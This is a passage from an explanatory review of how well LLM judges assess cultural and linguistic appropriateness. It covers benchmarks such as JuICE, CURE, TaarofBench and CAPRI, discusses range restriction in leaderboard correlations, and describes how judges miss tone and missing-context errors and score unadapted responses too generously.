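But the method measures agreement with a ranking that the judges themselves produce. Xu and colleagues warn that $\gamma$ is not "a measure of objective correctness". Suppose seven of eight judges prefer direct refusals whoever the reader is. The models that write direct emails will get the highest quality scores, and the seven judges will look reliable. The eighth, which correctly picks indirect emails for Japanese suppliers, will keep disagreeing with the ranking. Since the method doesn't allow a negative $\gamma$, it would push that judge's weight towards zero. Xu and colleagues also assume that the judges' errors are independent, and a preference that seven judges share breaks that assumption.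 The method can find judges that choose at random, but without labels from readers it can't show whether a preference that most judges share is right.

### When experts are the only answer key

As with the emails, no program can check which of two research proposals is more promising. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and tested whether models prefer the same proposal as experienced researchers. Anthropic, where two of the three work, says the team looked for cases where humans agree, because they often disagree about such questions. The best model matched the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs. The team estimated that an experienced researcher would match it on 77%.

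The test is small, with a 95% margin of error of about ±10 percentage points, so the best model's 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. But it is far enough below 77% that the model was probably a worse judge of proposals than an experienced researcher.

Limited effort may also have lowered both the human and model scores on *TASTE*. One reader of the forum post objected that the human reviewers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model had used little reasoning and no web search. *TASTE* is easier than real decisions because it uses proposals on which researchers agree, and AlignEval's filter made its test easier in the same way. Strong models did well on the clear cases left in AlignEval but struggled on *TASTE*, even though its cases were also clear.

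### Choosing among the top few

The strong correlations in AlignEval and the reshuffled rankings elsewhere can both be right, because they often cover different ranges of ability. A correlation measured across very weak and very strong models is a much weaker guide to choosing between a few strong ones. Statisticians call this range restriction. Height, for example, would predict basketball skill well in a random crowd but poorly within a professional team, where everyone is tall.

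Suppose Arena ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with judging skill across all models. The ratings then account for 64% of the variation in judging skill (0.8 squared), and other things, such as how a company trained its model, account for the remaining 36%. Now suppose a developer considers only the top models, whose ratings are spread a quarter as widely. Variation grows with the square of the spread, so the part due to ratings shrinks to a sixteenth, from 0.64 to 0.04, while the part due to other things stays at 0.36. Among these models, the ratings account for only 10% of the variation (0.04 out of 0.40), and the correlation is about 0.32, the square root of 0.10.

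In general, if $r$ is the correlation across all models and $u$ is the spread of ratings on the shortlist divided by the spread across all models, the correlation on the shortlist is

$$r_{\text{shortlist}}=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

The formula assumes that judging skill rises steadily with the rating and that the other influences vary as much among strong models as among weak ones. If ratings and judging skill also follow bell curves, the higher-rated of two randomly chosen models is the better judge about 80% of the time when the correlation is 0.8, and about 60% of the time when it is 0.32.

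AlignEval's published scores show the effect in practice. The 23 models ranged from 10th to 119th on LMArena. Repeating the comparison with only the ten highest-ranked of them gives much lower rank correlations between Arena position and judging:

| Source of the correct verdicts | All 23 models | Top ten only |
|---|---|---|
| People (HelpSteer3) | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.89 | 0.48 |

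Qwen 2.5 72B ranked lowest of the ten models on Arena but was the third-best judge of human preferences. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had the second-highest Arena rank of the ten but came eighth as a judge. A developer who chose between these two by Arena rank would have picked the worse judge.

With only ten models, the true correlation behind the 0.20 could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7, so the ranking might still carry some useful information. Errors in the scores also lower the correlation more when the models are close together. Still, the table shows that a developer can't apply the full group's 0.81 to a shortlist.

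When models differ greatly in general strength, most tests separate the strong from the weak, so their scores correlate with each other and almost any test can look like a good predictor. Across the same 23 models, IFEval scores had a correlation of 0.92 with Arena position, higher than that of any of the three judging tests. Yet IFEval mostly checks whether models follow simple instructions, such as how to format an answer, which has little to do with judging.

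The top 15 models on the current leaderboard, out of 427, fall within a very narrow range of 34 points. If the relationship in AlignEval holds for newer models, the ranking gives a developer good reason to prefer any of those 15 to a model near the bottom, but very little reason to prefer the first to the fifteenth. This applies only to judging general quality, because none of these correlations comes from pairs that differ in how well they suit a reader's culture.

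## Do highly ranked models notice when a response does not fit a culture?

No published study seems to have tested LMArena's top models on matched pairs of culturally adapted and unadapted responses labelled by local readers. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, though it tested reward models rather than chatbots. Each social situation had three answers of similar length, style and fluency. One followed the local norm, one was plausible but left out the culturally important step, and one went against the norm.

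In one situation, colleagues at a German workplace give someone a farewell present. The appropriate answer is to open it in front of the group, but the general-purpose reward models preferred the opposite answer, which is to thank everyone warmly and open it later in private. Across all the situations, these models could do well at telling the appropriate answer from the generic one, but were much less reliable at telling it from the opposite one. A possible reason is that even a model that hasn't learned the norm can favor a specific answer over a vague one. The appropriate and opposite answers are both specific, so choosing reliably between them requires having learned the norm.

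The same reward models also picked the answer they rated highest out of eight for questions from CultureForest, another benchmark of cultural norms. Random choices scored 56.9 on average. All seven general-purpose models scored lower, from 55.3 to 56.7, and lower still when choosing from 16 answers. One of them, the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM, scored 90.4% on a translated test of general judging, according to Zhang and colleagues.

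The models did better on the researchers' own set of 222 questions, where INF-ORM's choices averaged 3.82 out of 5, compared with 3.60 for random choices. The researchers also trained a model with only 0.6 billion parameters on cultural preferences, and its choices averaged 3.84. GPT models supplied both the training preferences and the scores on this test, which probably helped this model, but it also beat every general-purpose model on CultureForest. The norms came from existing collections, so these results show agreement with written norms rather than with local readers.

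Zhang and colleagues' tests also show that a general judging score can be misleading. GPT-4o and RRM-7B, a small model trained to reason before judging, scored almost the same on general judging in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, at 80.3% and 79.9%. When they had to pick the culturally correct answer out of four, GPT-4o scored 72.3% and RRM-7B only 40.9%, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers attribute this to training on mostly mathematical and coding preferences. With their own cultural training, they raised a Qwen model of similar size from 62.6% to 78.8%, above GPT-4o.

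General ability still helps to rule out weak judges. *InsideOut* (2025) needed a judge to tell whether an interview script took an insider's or an outsider's view of a culture. OpenAI's o4-mini reached a kappa of 0.53 with two expert annotators, who reached about 0.60 with each other. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.16, which means it agreed with them less often than expected by chance. But *MENLO* (2025), which uses 6,423 pairs of responses in 47 language varieties to test whether an answer reads as if a native speaker wrote it, found that even capable judges without special training fell short of human annotators.

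### Finding the errors that local readers notice

The most detailed evidence on recent, highly ranked models comes from *JuICE* (2026), where a judge reads one response at a time and marks the passages that are wrong for the culture or language. Some errors are thin, meaning that a reader can check them, such as a grammar mistake or a false statement about a festival. Others are thick, and depend on associations, tone or missing context. A story can contain thick errors without saying anything false. One set in Bangladesh might put a character in a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall, and one set in Indonesia might mention jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies.

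The dataset has 1,050 responses from three language models, written for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. They are stories, creative ideas and practical advice, in English and in each country's main language. Another model removed grammatical errors so that they wouldn't dominate the results.

Forty-four native speakers then marked errors in the responses. Two of them read each response separately, highlighted what seemed wrong and explained why. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did the same. In a second round, each annotator checked the errors that the other annotator and the models had found. An error stayed in the dataset only if every annotator who checked it accepted it. This left 7,470 errors, 40.5% of them thick.

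In the main test, ten judges tried to find these passages. A marked passage counted as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with a known error, with the shared words making up more than 20% of all the words in either passage. Precision is the share of a judge's marks that are correct, and recall is the share of known errors that it finds. F1 combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

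A judge needs both to score well, since marking every sentence would give high recall but poor precision.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.465 | 0.554 | 0.505 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.478 | 0.516 | 0.496 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.386 | 0.578 | 0.463 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.551 | 0.362 | 0.437 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.595 | 0.340 | 0.430 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.321 | 0.385 | 0.350 |
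| gpt-oss-120b | 0.312 | 0.386 | 0.344 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.400 | 0.225 | 0.288 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.209 | 0.434 | 0.281 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.198 | 0.379 | 0.251 |

Even the best judge missed almost half of the errors, and more than half of its marks were false alarms. The dataset left out errors that the checkers disagreed on, so some of these false alarms may be errors that only some local readers would recognise.

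### Does the order match the leaderboards?

JuICE doesn't compare its results with LMArena or MMLU-Pro, and a proper correlation would need both scores for all ten judges. An informal comparison gives mixed results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the MMLU-Pro leader in early 2026, also came first on JuICE. From each company, the larger model beat the smaller one: Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 mini, and Claude Opus 4.7 beat Claude Haiku 4.5.

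A model's standing was a poorer guide when the models came from different companies. Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's leading model, scored below Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper Google model. It beat Gemma 4 31B, a small open model, by only 0.007 in F1, less than the roughly 0.017 by which Gemma's own F1 varied from prompt to prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also nearly tied when Ayad and colleagues compared judges with local majorities.

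The order also depends on what the developer needs. Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 marked fewer passages than the leaders, but their marks were more often right. On F0.5, a standard variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision, Gemma 4 comes first with about 0.52, followed by Opus 4.7 with 0.50, GPT-5.5 with 0.49 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.48. A developer who wants to reject bad emails automatically might prefer this measure. If a person will check every warning, recall matters more, and the developer might choose Gemini 3 Flash.

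Gemini and GPT models may also have had an advantage, because earlier models from the same families helped find the errors, and newer ones may tend to notice the same things. Human annotators found an average of 2.26 errors per response, while the finished dataset has about 7.1, so the two earlier models probably found most of them.

The researchers therefore repeated the test using only the errors that people had found. Gemma 4 then had the best F1, at 0.26, and Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had 0.25, so Gemini's lead disappeared. These low scores exaggerate the problem, because finding a real error that only the models had noticed now counts as a false alarm. Recall doesn't have this flaw, but even the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a recall of only 0.48, which means that every judge missed more than half of the errors that local readers had noticed for themselves.

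In another version of the test, models judged whether a single sentence contained an error, so the exact boundaries of a passage no longer mattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro led again, with an F1 of 0.57. Opus 4.7 fell to 0.37, below Haiku 4.5 at 0.40, because it found only 24% of the faulty sentences. Opus's accuracy was 85%, but its scores imply that about 18% of the sentences contained an error, so a judge that called every sentence error-free would be about 82% accurate.

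### Missing context is hardest to find

For the six judges with the best F1, recall was generally lower for thick errors than for thin ones:

| Kind of error | Type | Lowest and highest recall |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language mistakes | Thin | 0.36–0.72 |
| False facts about the culture | Thin | 0.38–0.69 |
| Wrong associations | Thick | 0.25–0.55 |
| Concepts drawn too broadly or narrowly | Thick | 0.28–0.47 |
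| Missing context | Thick | 0.19–0.31 |

The models that helped build the dataset showed the same tendency. Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors that human annotators found, compared with 39.1% of those Gemini found and 24.0% of those GPT found.

Checking facts more carefully doesn't solve this. When the researchers broke each response into claims and looked them up, the method's F1 was 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google Search. They also checked responses against a collection of cultural norms, which included the norm that garlic bread in South Korea is often sweet. Because of that norm, a response passed when it said that modern Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream, a combination Korean annotators found unnatural.

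The abrupt email about the broken pumps leaves out the thanks that the Japanese supplier would expect, which is the kind of fault that judges missed most often. A judge that noticed the omission 19% to 31% of the time, and otherwise guessed between the two drafts, would pick the better one only 60% to 66% of the time.

Seeing both drafts together may make the omission easier to spot. Yuan and colleagues' reward models were better at rejecting an answer that left out the key step than at rejecting one that took the wrong step.

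JuICE's annotators came mainly from universities and the recruitment site Prolific, so older or less educated readers might mark different errors. The mix of errors also differed between the four countries, so comparing scores across countries doesn't show which culture a judge understands best.

### How much do definitions and examples help?

A developer can tell the judge what thick errors look like. The JuICE researchers gave Gemma 4 definitions of the error categories and example paragraphs with the errors marked, then averaged the results over four differently worded prompts:

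| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 0.598 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| With definitions | 0.549 | 0.367 | 0.438 |
| With examples | 0.521 | 0.379 | 0.435 |
| With both | 0.521 | 0.385 | 0.441 |
| With examples of thin errors only | 0.580 | 0.339 | 0.426 |

Giving the judge both definitions and examples raised its recall by 6.8 percentage points for thick errors and 4.5 for thin ones. The judge also raised more false alarms, so F1 hardly changed. By a rough calculation, it marked 30% more passages, and only about a quarter of the extra marks were correct.

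When the examples in the prompt contained only thin errors, the judge's recall fell in four of the five thick categories. A developer who shows a judge several emails with factual mistakes may therefore make it more likely to miss problems with tone. Even with the best prompt, the judge found thin errors more easily than thick ones, and the researchers doubt that instructions can make up for cultural knowledge a model lacks.

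### Scores that are too generous

Judges that miss thick errors will tend to score unadapted responses highly. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with 19 members of five African communities. Seven language models wrote a total of 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes. Community members and judges then scored each story from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted the community.

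For the Xichangana community in Mozambique, the human average was 24.5, while the judges' averages were between 60 and 69. The stories were in fluent Portuguese, but one reader said the grammar sounded Brazilian. Another objected to a character wearing a hat during a hospital visit, which is disrespectful there. Others complained about what the stories lacked. An AmaXhosa reader, for example, called one "a story anybody from any culture could narrate".

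Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 overrated Xichangana stories but scored Kikuyu stories 14 to 16 points lower than Kikuyu readers did. A developer who used either model to compare a chatbot's stories in the two languages would therefore misjudge the difference by roughly 50 to 60 points.

Within one community, it matters more whether a judge puts the stories in the right order. The correlations between the judges' scores and the community's scores show how well each judge did:

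| Community | Kimi K2.6 | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.5 | Qwen 3.5 122B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Hausa | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Kikuyu | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Xichangana | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| AmaXhosa | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

Correlations varied much more by community than by judge. Every judge did well on Luo stories and poorly on AmaXhosa ones. Qwen 3.5 9B, the smallest Qwen judge, had a higher correlation than GPT-5.5 in three of the five communities. Each community had about 40 stories, so the gaps between judges could easily be due to chance, but the gap between Luo and AmaXhosa is too large to be explained that way.

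Disagreement among readers may lower the correlation. Ayad and colleagues found that their judges agreed most with the local majority in countries where annotators agreed with one another. But Luo and AmaXhosa readers were about equally consistent, so reader disagreement can't explain why the judges did so much worse on AmaXhosa stories. It may explain part of the Xichangana result, where readers agreed less and gave nearly all stories similar low marks.

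The size of a judge's error can also depend on what it is grading. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a native speaker marked the same answers on scales from 0 to 2. They gave the same mark for language quality 90.9% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.83. For cultural accuracy, Gemini's marks averaged 0.574 and the native speaker's averaged 0.054, with kappa below 0.12.

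Kappa is a harsh measure here because the native speaker gave nearly every answer a zero. Still, an average score more than ten times the native speaker's is a serious error. Gemini might have seemed a good choice based on a knowledge test, since it answered 97.2% of the same questions correctly in multiple-choice form. When it had to explain the answers itself, the native speaker rated only 26.0% of its explanations fully correct.

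The scores for pragmatic proficiency (whether an answer suited the situation) are more encouraging. Gemini and the native speaker gave the same mark only 22.1% of the time, but their scores had a rank correlation of 0.88. Much of that correlation may come from easy cases, because the two smallest models often produced broken or repetitive text in Igbo. Ranking two fluent answers by tact would be a harder test. The study had only one human rater, so some of the disagreement may reflect personal judgment.

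*DIWALI* tested how well seven models adapted American arithmetic problems for Indian readers. On a scale from 0 to 5 for cultural relevance, the five human raters gave the best system an average of 2.68 and the worst 0.75. Mistral 7B, as judge, gave the same two systems 3.25 and 3.21, so its scores barely reflected the large difference the human raters found.

Many of the adaptations changed only the surface of a problem. One changed Billy selling DVDs on a Tuesday to Rohan selling CDs on Diwali. The name and the festival are Indian, but selling CDs has no particular connection with Diwali. A judge that looks for cultural keywords would still reward the change. The two judges, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, are too small to show how a leading model would have done.

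Judges tend to give the same answer a higher score when it is in a language with less training data. This pattern appears across 23 languages, in both open judges and leading commercial ones. Pairwise accuracy can hide it, because both answers in a pair are in the same language and their scores rise by about the same amount. The judges were over 90% accurate on pairs, but when one pass mark was used for all languages, acceptance rates differed by up to 43%. Judges also tended to give higher scores when they were less certain, although uncertainty explained only part of the effect.

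This can't fully explain the Xichangana scores, since Portuguese is widely used and has plenty of training data. Developers therefore have to check the pass mark for each community as well as each language.

### When the judge has the norm in front of it

Some judges agree with people much more closely. *CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) used GPT-5 to grade ten models' answers about whether behaviour was acceptable in a particular culture. Three trained annotators graded 400 of the answers with the same rubrics. GPT-5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.72 to 0.81, depending on the measure. Its kappa with the annotators on whether an answer was correct was 0.79, close to the 0.82 they reached with each other.

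The task gave the judge more help than JuICE did. For three of the four measures, the prompt included the relevant norm, and the judge had to decide whether the explanation reflected it. The fourth prompt identified a cultural symbol, for which the benchmark had a reference description. GPT-5 could do much of this by comparing two texts. In JuICE, the judge had to work out which conventions applied and then notice that a long response broke one of them.

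The human graders were different too. CURE's tests cover as many as 145 countries, so its three graders can't have been local readers for most of the answers. They probably relied on the written norms as well, which would make it easier for GPT-5 to agree with them. JuICE's annotators had spent at least half their lives in the country concerned and could object to something that no written norm mentioned.

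Yuan and colleagues got a similar result when they gave GPT-5.6 Sol the relevant norm and asked it to mark answers. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.70 between annotators. Models may therefore be good at checking an answer against a stated norm, even if they often overlook one that nobody mentions.

Detailed instructions don't entirely remove the difficulty. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models as judges of answers about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. One question asked what Iraqis call their 25,000 and 10,000 dinar notes, which have nicknames based on their colours. Native-speaking experts listed the points a good answer should contain and the errors they had found in each answer, so the judge only had to confirm whether those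 errors were there.

| Judge | Average distance from the expert's score | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.2 points | −1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.6 points | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.4 points | +6.1 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.4 points | +6.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 13.0 points | +2.0 |

Four of the five judges were still too generous on average. All five judges' scores were also further from the experts' on cultural questions than on linguistic ones, by 1.8 to 4.8 points. Some items on the lists, such as whether an answer used authentic Iraqi phrasing, still needed a native speaker to judge them. The study comes from Perle AI, which used its own network of experts. Only one expert marked each answer, so part of the gap may reflect the experts' own inconsistency, but their lists gave the judges far more help than most developers could provide.

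Written norms also leave out people who don't follow the general pattern. Vo and Koyejo examined the 78 answers on which GPT-5 and the annotators disagreed most. In 38%, the difficulty was a fine distinction between subgroups, and in another 32%, GPT-5 had missed which of several conflicting norms took priority. A note saying that Japanese suppliers prefer indirect refusals would likewise not fit the young founder in Osaka, who prefers a direct one.

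## Does knowing a convention mean judging by it?

A judge can know a convention and still not use it. Suppose that at the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver says "Be my guest this time." The offer is probably taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often make offers they don't expect the other person to accept. The passenger should insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show how a polite answer can be wrong, since a passenger who thanks the driver warmly and gets out has broken the convention.

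The example involves four separate abilities:

- Knowing the convention. The model can explain what taarof is and that passengers should insist on paying.
- Seeing that it applies. The model realises that this driver's offer is a ritual one.
- Following it. In the passenger's place, the model writes a reply that insists on paying.
- Recognising whether another answer follows it. The model reads a reply that accepts the free ride and marks it as unsuitable.

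A judge has to know the convention, recognise that it applies and tell whether an answer follows it, but it doesn't have to write the passenger's reply. A knowledge score or an Arena rating is therefore a good guide to how well a model judges only if models that are good at one of these tasks also tend to be good at the others.

### What models know

Even leading models have incomplete knowledge of everyday norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with survey ratings of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. The models severely underestimated how much the societies differ. For many scenarios, they were also poor at identifying which societies found the behaviour more acceptable. They did better on some topics, especially kissing and flirting, and modestly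 better when asked in the local survey language.

A judge that underestimates these differences would probably hold a passenger in Iran and a passenger in Australia to much the same standard.

### Seeing that a convention applies

Knowing about taarof isn't enough, because it is out of place in some situations. An Iranian employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first. But if an employee brings a traditional drink to a meeting and offers some to the CEO, the CEO should accept, because declining could seem disrespectful.

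Gohari Sadr and colleagues built TaarofBench, a set of 450 such scenarios, and asked five models from 2024 to reply. The models replied suitably in 76% to 93% of the scenarios where taarof was out of place, but in only 34% to 42% of those where it was expected. A model with no information about taarof that accepted every offer would also do well where taarof was out of place, so the high scores don't show that the models can recognize those situations. People from outside Iran showed the same pattern, scoring 82% where taarof was out of place and 42% where it was expected. Native Persian speakers scored 91% and 82%.

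A wrong reply doesn't show whether the model missed the ritual or noticed it and still answered badly. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) separates two similar questions in its audit of NormAd-ETI, a test with 2,615 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The test asks whether a person's behaviour is acceptable, and the model can answer yes, no or neither. "Neither" is correct when the rule attached to the story doesn't apply to it, but the prompt doesn't explain this. For example, one story is about greeting a host and thanking her before leaving, but its rule is about dressing neatly.

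The researchers asked seven models separately whether the rule applied and, for stories where it did, whether the behaviour followed it. They scored the answers with Youden's $J$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers:

| Information in the prompt | Does the rule apply? | Does the behaviour follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| The specific rule | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| The country and a general value | 0.24 | 0.68 |
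| The country only | 0.05 | 0.53 |

When given only a country name, the models could often still tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable, but they could hardly tell whether a rule applied. This is partly because the prompt no longer included the rule whose relevance they had to judge. The low score therefore isn't good evidence that models can't recognise when a convention applies.

The results do show that a single score can hide which ability is failing. On the original question, average accuracy fell from 78% when the prompt included the rule to 55% when it gave only the country. Most of that drop came from the stories where "neither" was the correct answer. Accuracy on those fell from 47% to 5%. Explaining what "neither" meant helped with those stories when the rule was in the prompt, but it made the models worse at the others.

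The five small models also mixed up whether a rule applied and whether the behaviour followed it. Even when given the rule, they were on average 38 percentage points more likely to label it as not applicable when the behaviour broke it than when the behaviour followed it. A judge with this bias could label taarof as irrelevant when the passenger accepts the free ride, and so fail to mark the acceptance as a mistake.

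The two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, showed almost no such difference. Asking a small Gemma model to write a short rationale before answering cut its gap from 56 points to 15.

### Following a convention in an answer

A model may also work out the cultural context it needs and then not use it in its answer. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested this with units of measurement in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*. Units are easier to grade than manners because most countries have a standard. Their dataset, CAPRI, has 4,992 English conversations with users from ten countries. In 3,672 of them, the user asks about the temperature, distance, speed, room size or price in a picture. The others are about times of day and quantities, where no answer is clearly correct.

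The six versions of each conversation range from no information about the user to a plain "I am from France". In between, the user gives one or two hints, such as buying something from the French shop Fnac or giving a phone number in the French format. People who had lived in the countries chose the right unit 91% of the time, so the hints were clear enough.

The researchers gave the models two separate tasks. In one, the model named the user's country. In the other, it answered the user's question with a number and a unit, and the researchers scored only the unit. For the second task, they told the model to suit its answer to the user's cultural background, but didn't tell it to work out that background first.

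One hint raised the share of correctly named countries from almost zero to about 80%, and two hints made it nearly perfect. The share of correct units rose much more slowly, from a starting point of 30% to 60%, which was higher because a model can often guess a plausible unit. A model that always answered in metric units and US dollars would be right in about 74% of the conversations, so even a fairly high score on units can be weak evidence of adaptation.

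When users stated their country, the gap between the two tasks narrowed for every model except Llama 3.2, so the models mostly knew the local units. When Miao and colleagues prompted them to work out the user's background before answering, the best models chose the right unit about as often as they named the right country, or more often, but smaller models still had a large gap. All the models tested were fairly small or inexpensive, so leading models may need less help.

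A developer could give a judge similar steps. The judge would first determine where the taxi ride takes place, then what a passenger there should do, and then whether the reply does it. This may help less with taarof than with temperature. Knowing that a user is French is enough to choose Celsius, but an Iranian driver might really mean the offer.

Other evidence that models know conventions without always following them is weaker than it looks. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries, asking them either to choose between two behaviours or to give advice in their own words. When the prompt named the country, the models chose the documented behaviour in 76% to 87% of cases but advised it in only 58% to 75%.

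Guessing could explain much of this difference, because a model that doesn't know the answer still has a 50% chance of choosing it. The best of the three, Qwen 3.5 27B, chose correctly 87% of the time. If it guessed whenever it didn't know, it knew the answer in about 75% of cases, and it gave the right advice in 75%. This correction is rough, because advice can be right by luck too, but it leaves no clear gap between what that model knew and what it advised.

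A second experiment gives better evidence that models can set aside what they know. In Indonesia, for example, a host should set a wrapped present aside to open later. When the prompt named the country but stated the opposite norm, the share of advice that matched the real norm fell to between 16% and 43%, lower than when the models were told nothing about the country. Arif and colleagues then stopped two of the models from reading the false statement while they answered. The share rose from 18% to 58% for Llama and from 14% to 67% for Gemma, about the same as without the statement, so both models still had the knowledge but had followed the prompt instead.

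A judge could therefore do worse with a mistaken note about local manners than with no note. The safety judges that kept to their own standards when the policy changed had the opposite problem, possibly because training gives models much firmer views on safety than on customs such as when to open a present.

The language of the prompt can also affect whether a model applies what it has learned. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated the taarof scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score on those where taarof was expected rose from 37% to 69%, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. The models had evidently learned more about taarof than their English answers showed. Adding 12 worked examples to the English prompt also raised Llama 3's score from 37% to 58%.

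### Recognising whether another answer follows it

A model that writes badly can still judge well. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compared the two roles on the same items, using three tasks:

- False assumptions. A question such as "How old is the current king of France?" assumes something untrue. The writer should reject the assumption, and the judge has to say whether an answer did. The actual questions were in German and about politics.
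- Word choice. The writer chooses between two words, such as "a" and "the", to complete a German sentence. People say "the sun" because there is only one, so "a sun" sounds wrong. The judge says whether a completed sentence is appropriate.
- Deduction. The writer fills in a colour so that a conclusion follows from a set of statements. The judge says whether a given conclusion follows.

They tested 14 models on word choice and deduction, and three of them on false assumptions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six models:

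| Model | Word choice, judging | Word choice, writing | Deduction, judging | Deduction, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82 | 100 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 | 97 | 41 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 67 | 47 | 50 |
| Mistral 7B | 96 | 60 | 56 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 45 | 51 | 3 |

The table leaves out Claude's deduction results because too many of its answers were in the wrong format to score.

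On word choice, ten of the 14 models judged better than they wrote. Similarly, on one of the two sets of false assumptions, GPT-4o judged 63% of answers correctly but rejected only 38% of the false claims itself. A model that would accept the free taxi ride might therefore still recognise that another model was wrong to accept it.

The deduction results support that idea less. Apart from GPT-5, no model judged more than 56% of the conclusions correctly, when guessing would give 50%. Llama's 51% for judging looks much better than its 3% for writing mainly because a judge has only two answers to choose from.

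The strongest models also showed the reverse pattern. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the right word every time but misjudged 14% and 18% of the sentences. GPT-4.1 wrote less well than either but judged better, so a developer who chose among the three by their writing would have picked a worse judge.

Judging an item correctly also did not reliably predict writing a good answer for it. On false political claims, GPT-4o wrote a good answer for 61% of the items it judged correctly and only 5% of those it misjudged. On word choice, however, it wrote the right word for 64% of the items it judged correctly and all of those it misjudged. Most of the other models also wrote the right word more often for the items they misjudged.

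Sieker and Zarrieß trace part of this to many models' tendency to write "a". These models wrote well where "a" was correct and badly where "the" was. As judges, they easily spotted a wrong "a" but sometimes accepted a wrong "the". None of the three tasks is about culture, and the researchers tried only one prompt for each role, but the results are enough to show that writing and judging need separate tests.

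A judge can also mistake a related quality for the one that matters. Gohari Sadr and colleagues ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, a politeness classifier. It rated 84.5% of them as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% did what taarof required. Many of the replies that broke the convention politely accepted an offer they should have refused at first, or gave thanks for a compliment they should have played down. If both figures cover the same replies, Polite Guard rated at least 73% of those that broke the convention as polite or somewhat polite. Polite Guard isn't an LLM judge, but an LLM judge that looked only for courtesy would make the same mistake.

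The study's own judge, GPT-4, had an easier task because the researchers gave it the expected behaviour for each scenario. It agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 50 replies, another case of a judge doing well when given the norm. But checking only for the expected behaviour can miss a bad reason. In one restaurant scenario, GPT-4o insisted on paying because it was customary "for the man to cover the meal". Under taarof, people do insist on paying, but not because of the other person's gender, and nobody had told GPT-4o that it was playing a man.

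LLM judges can struggle even with conventions that are visible in the wording. Korean speakers show formality through verb endings, and *LoCar* (2026), a test for voice assistants in cars, found that LLM judges often confused two similar polite forms. Adding a simple program that checks sentence endings raised agreement with human labels from 0.69 to 0.94. Such a program can't help with the taxi ride, because the passenger's reply contains no wrong ending or word. The fault is a missing refusal, similar to the missing context that judges overlooked most often in JuICE.

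### The same judge in another language

A judge may rank the same models differently even in closely related languages. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six models write customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. The instructions used the same templates in each language and varied details such as the industry, the customer's problem and the agent's experience. GPT-5-mini then judged 100 conversations per model in each language.

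The study reports that the judge ranked the models similarly across languages for grammar, readability and fluency, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.7 or higher. For coherence, it reports almost no agreement, with a tau of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. The coherence result is doubtful, because the average coherence scores in the same paper rank the six models in nearly the same order in all three languages, which would give a tau of about 0.8.

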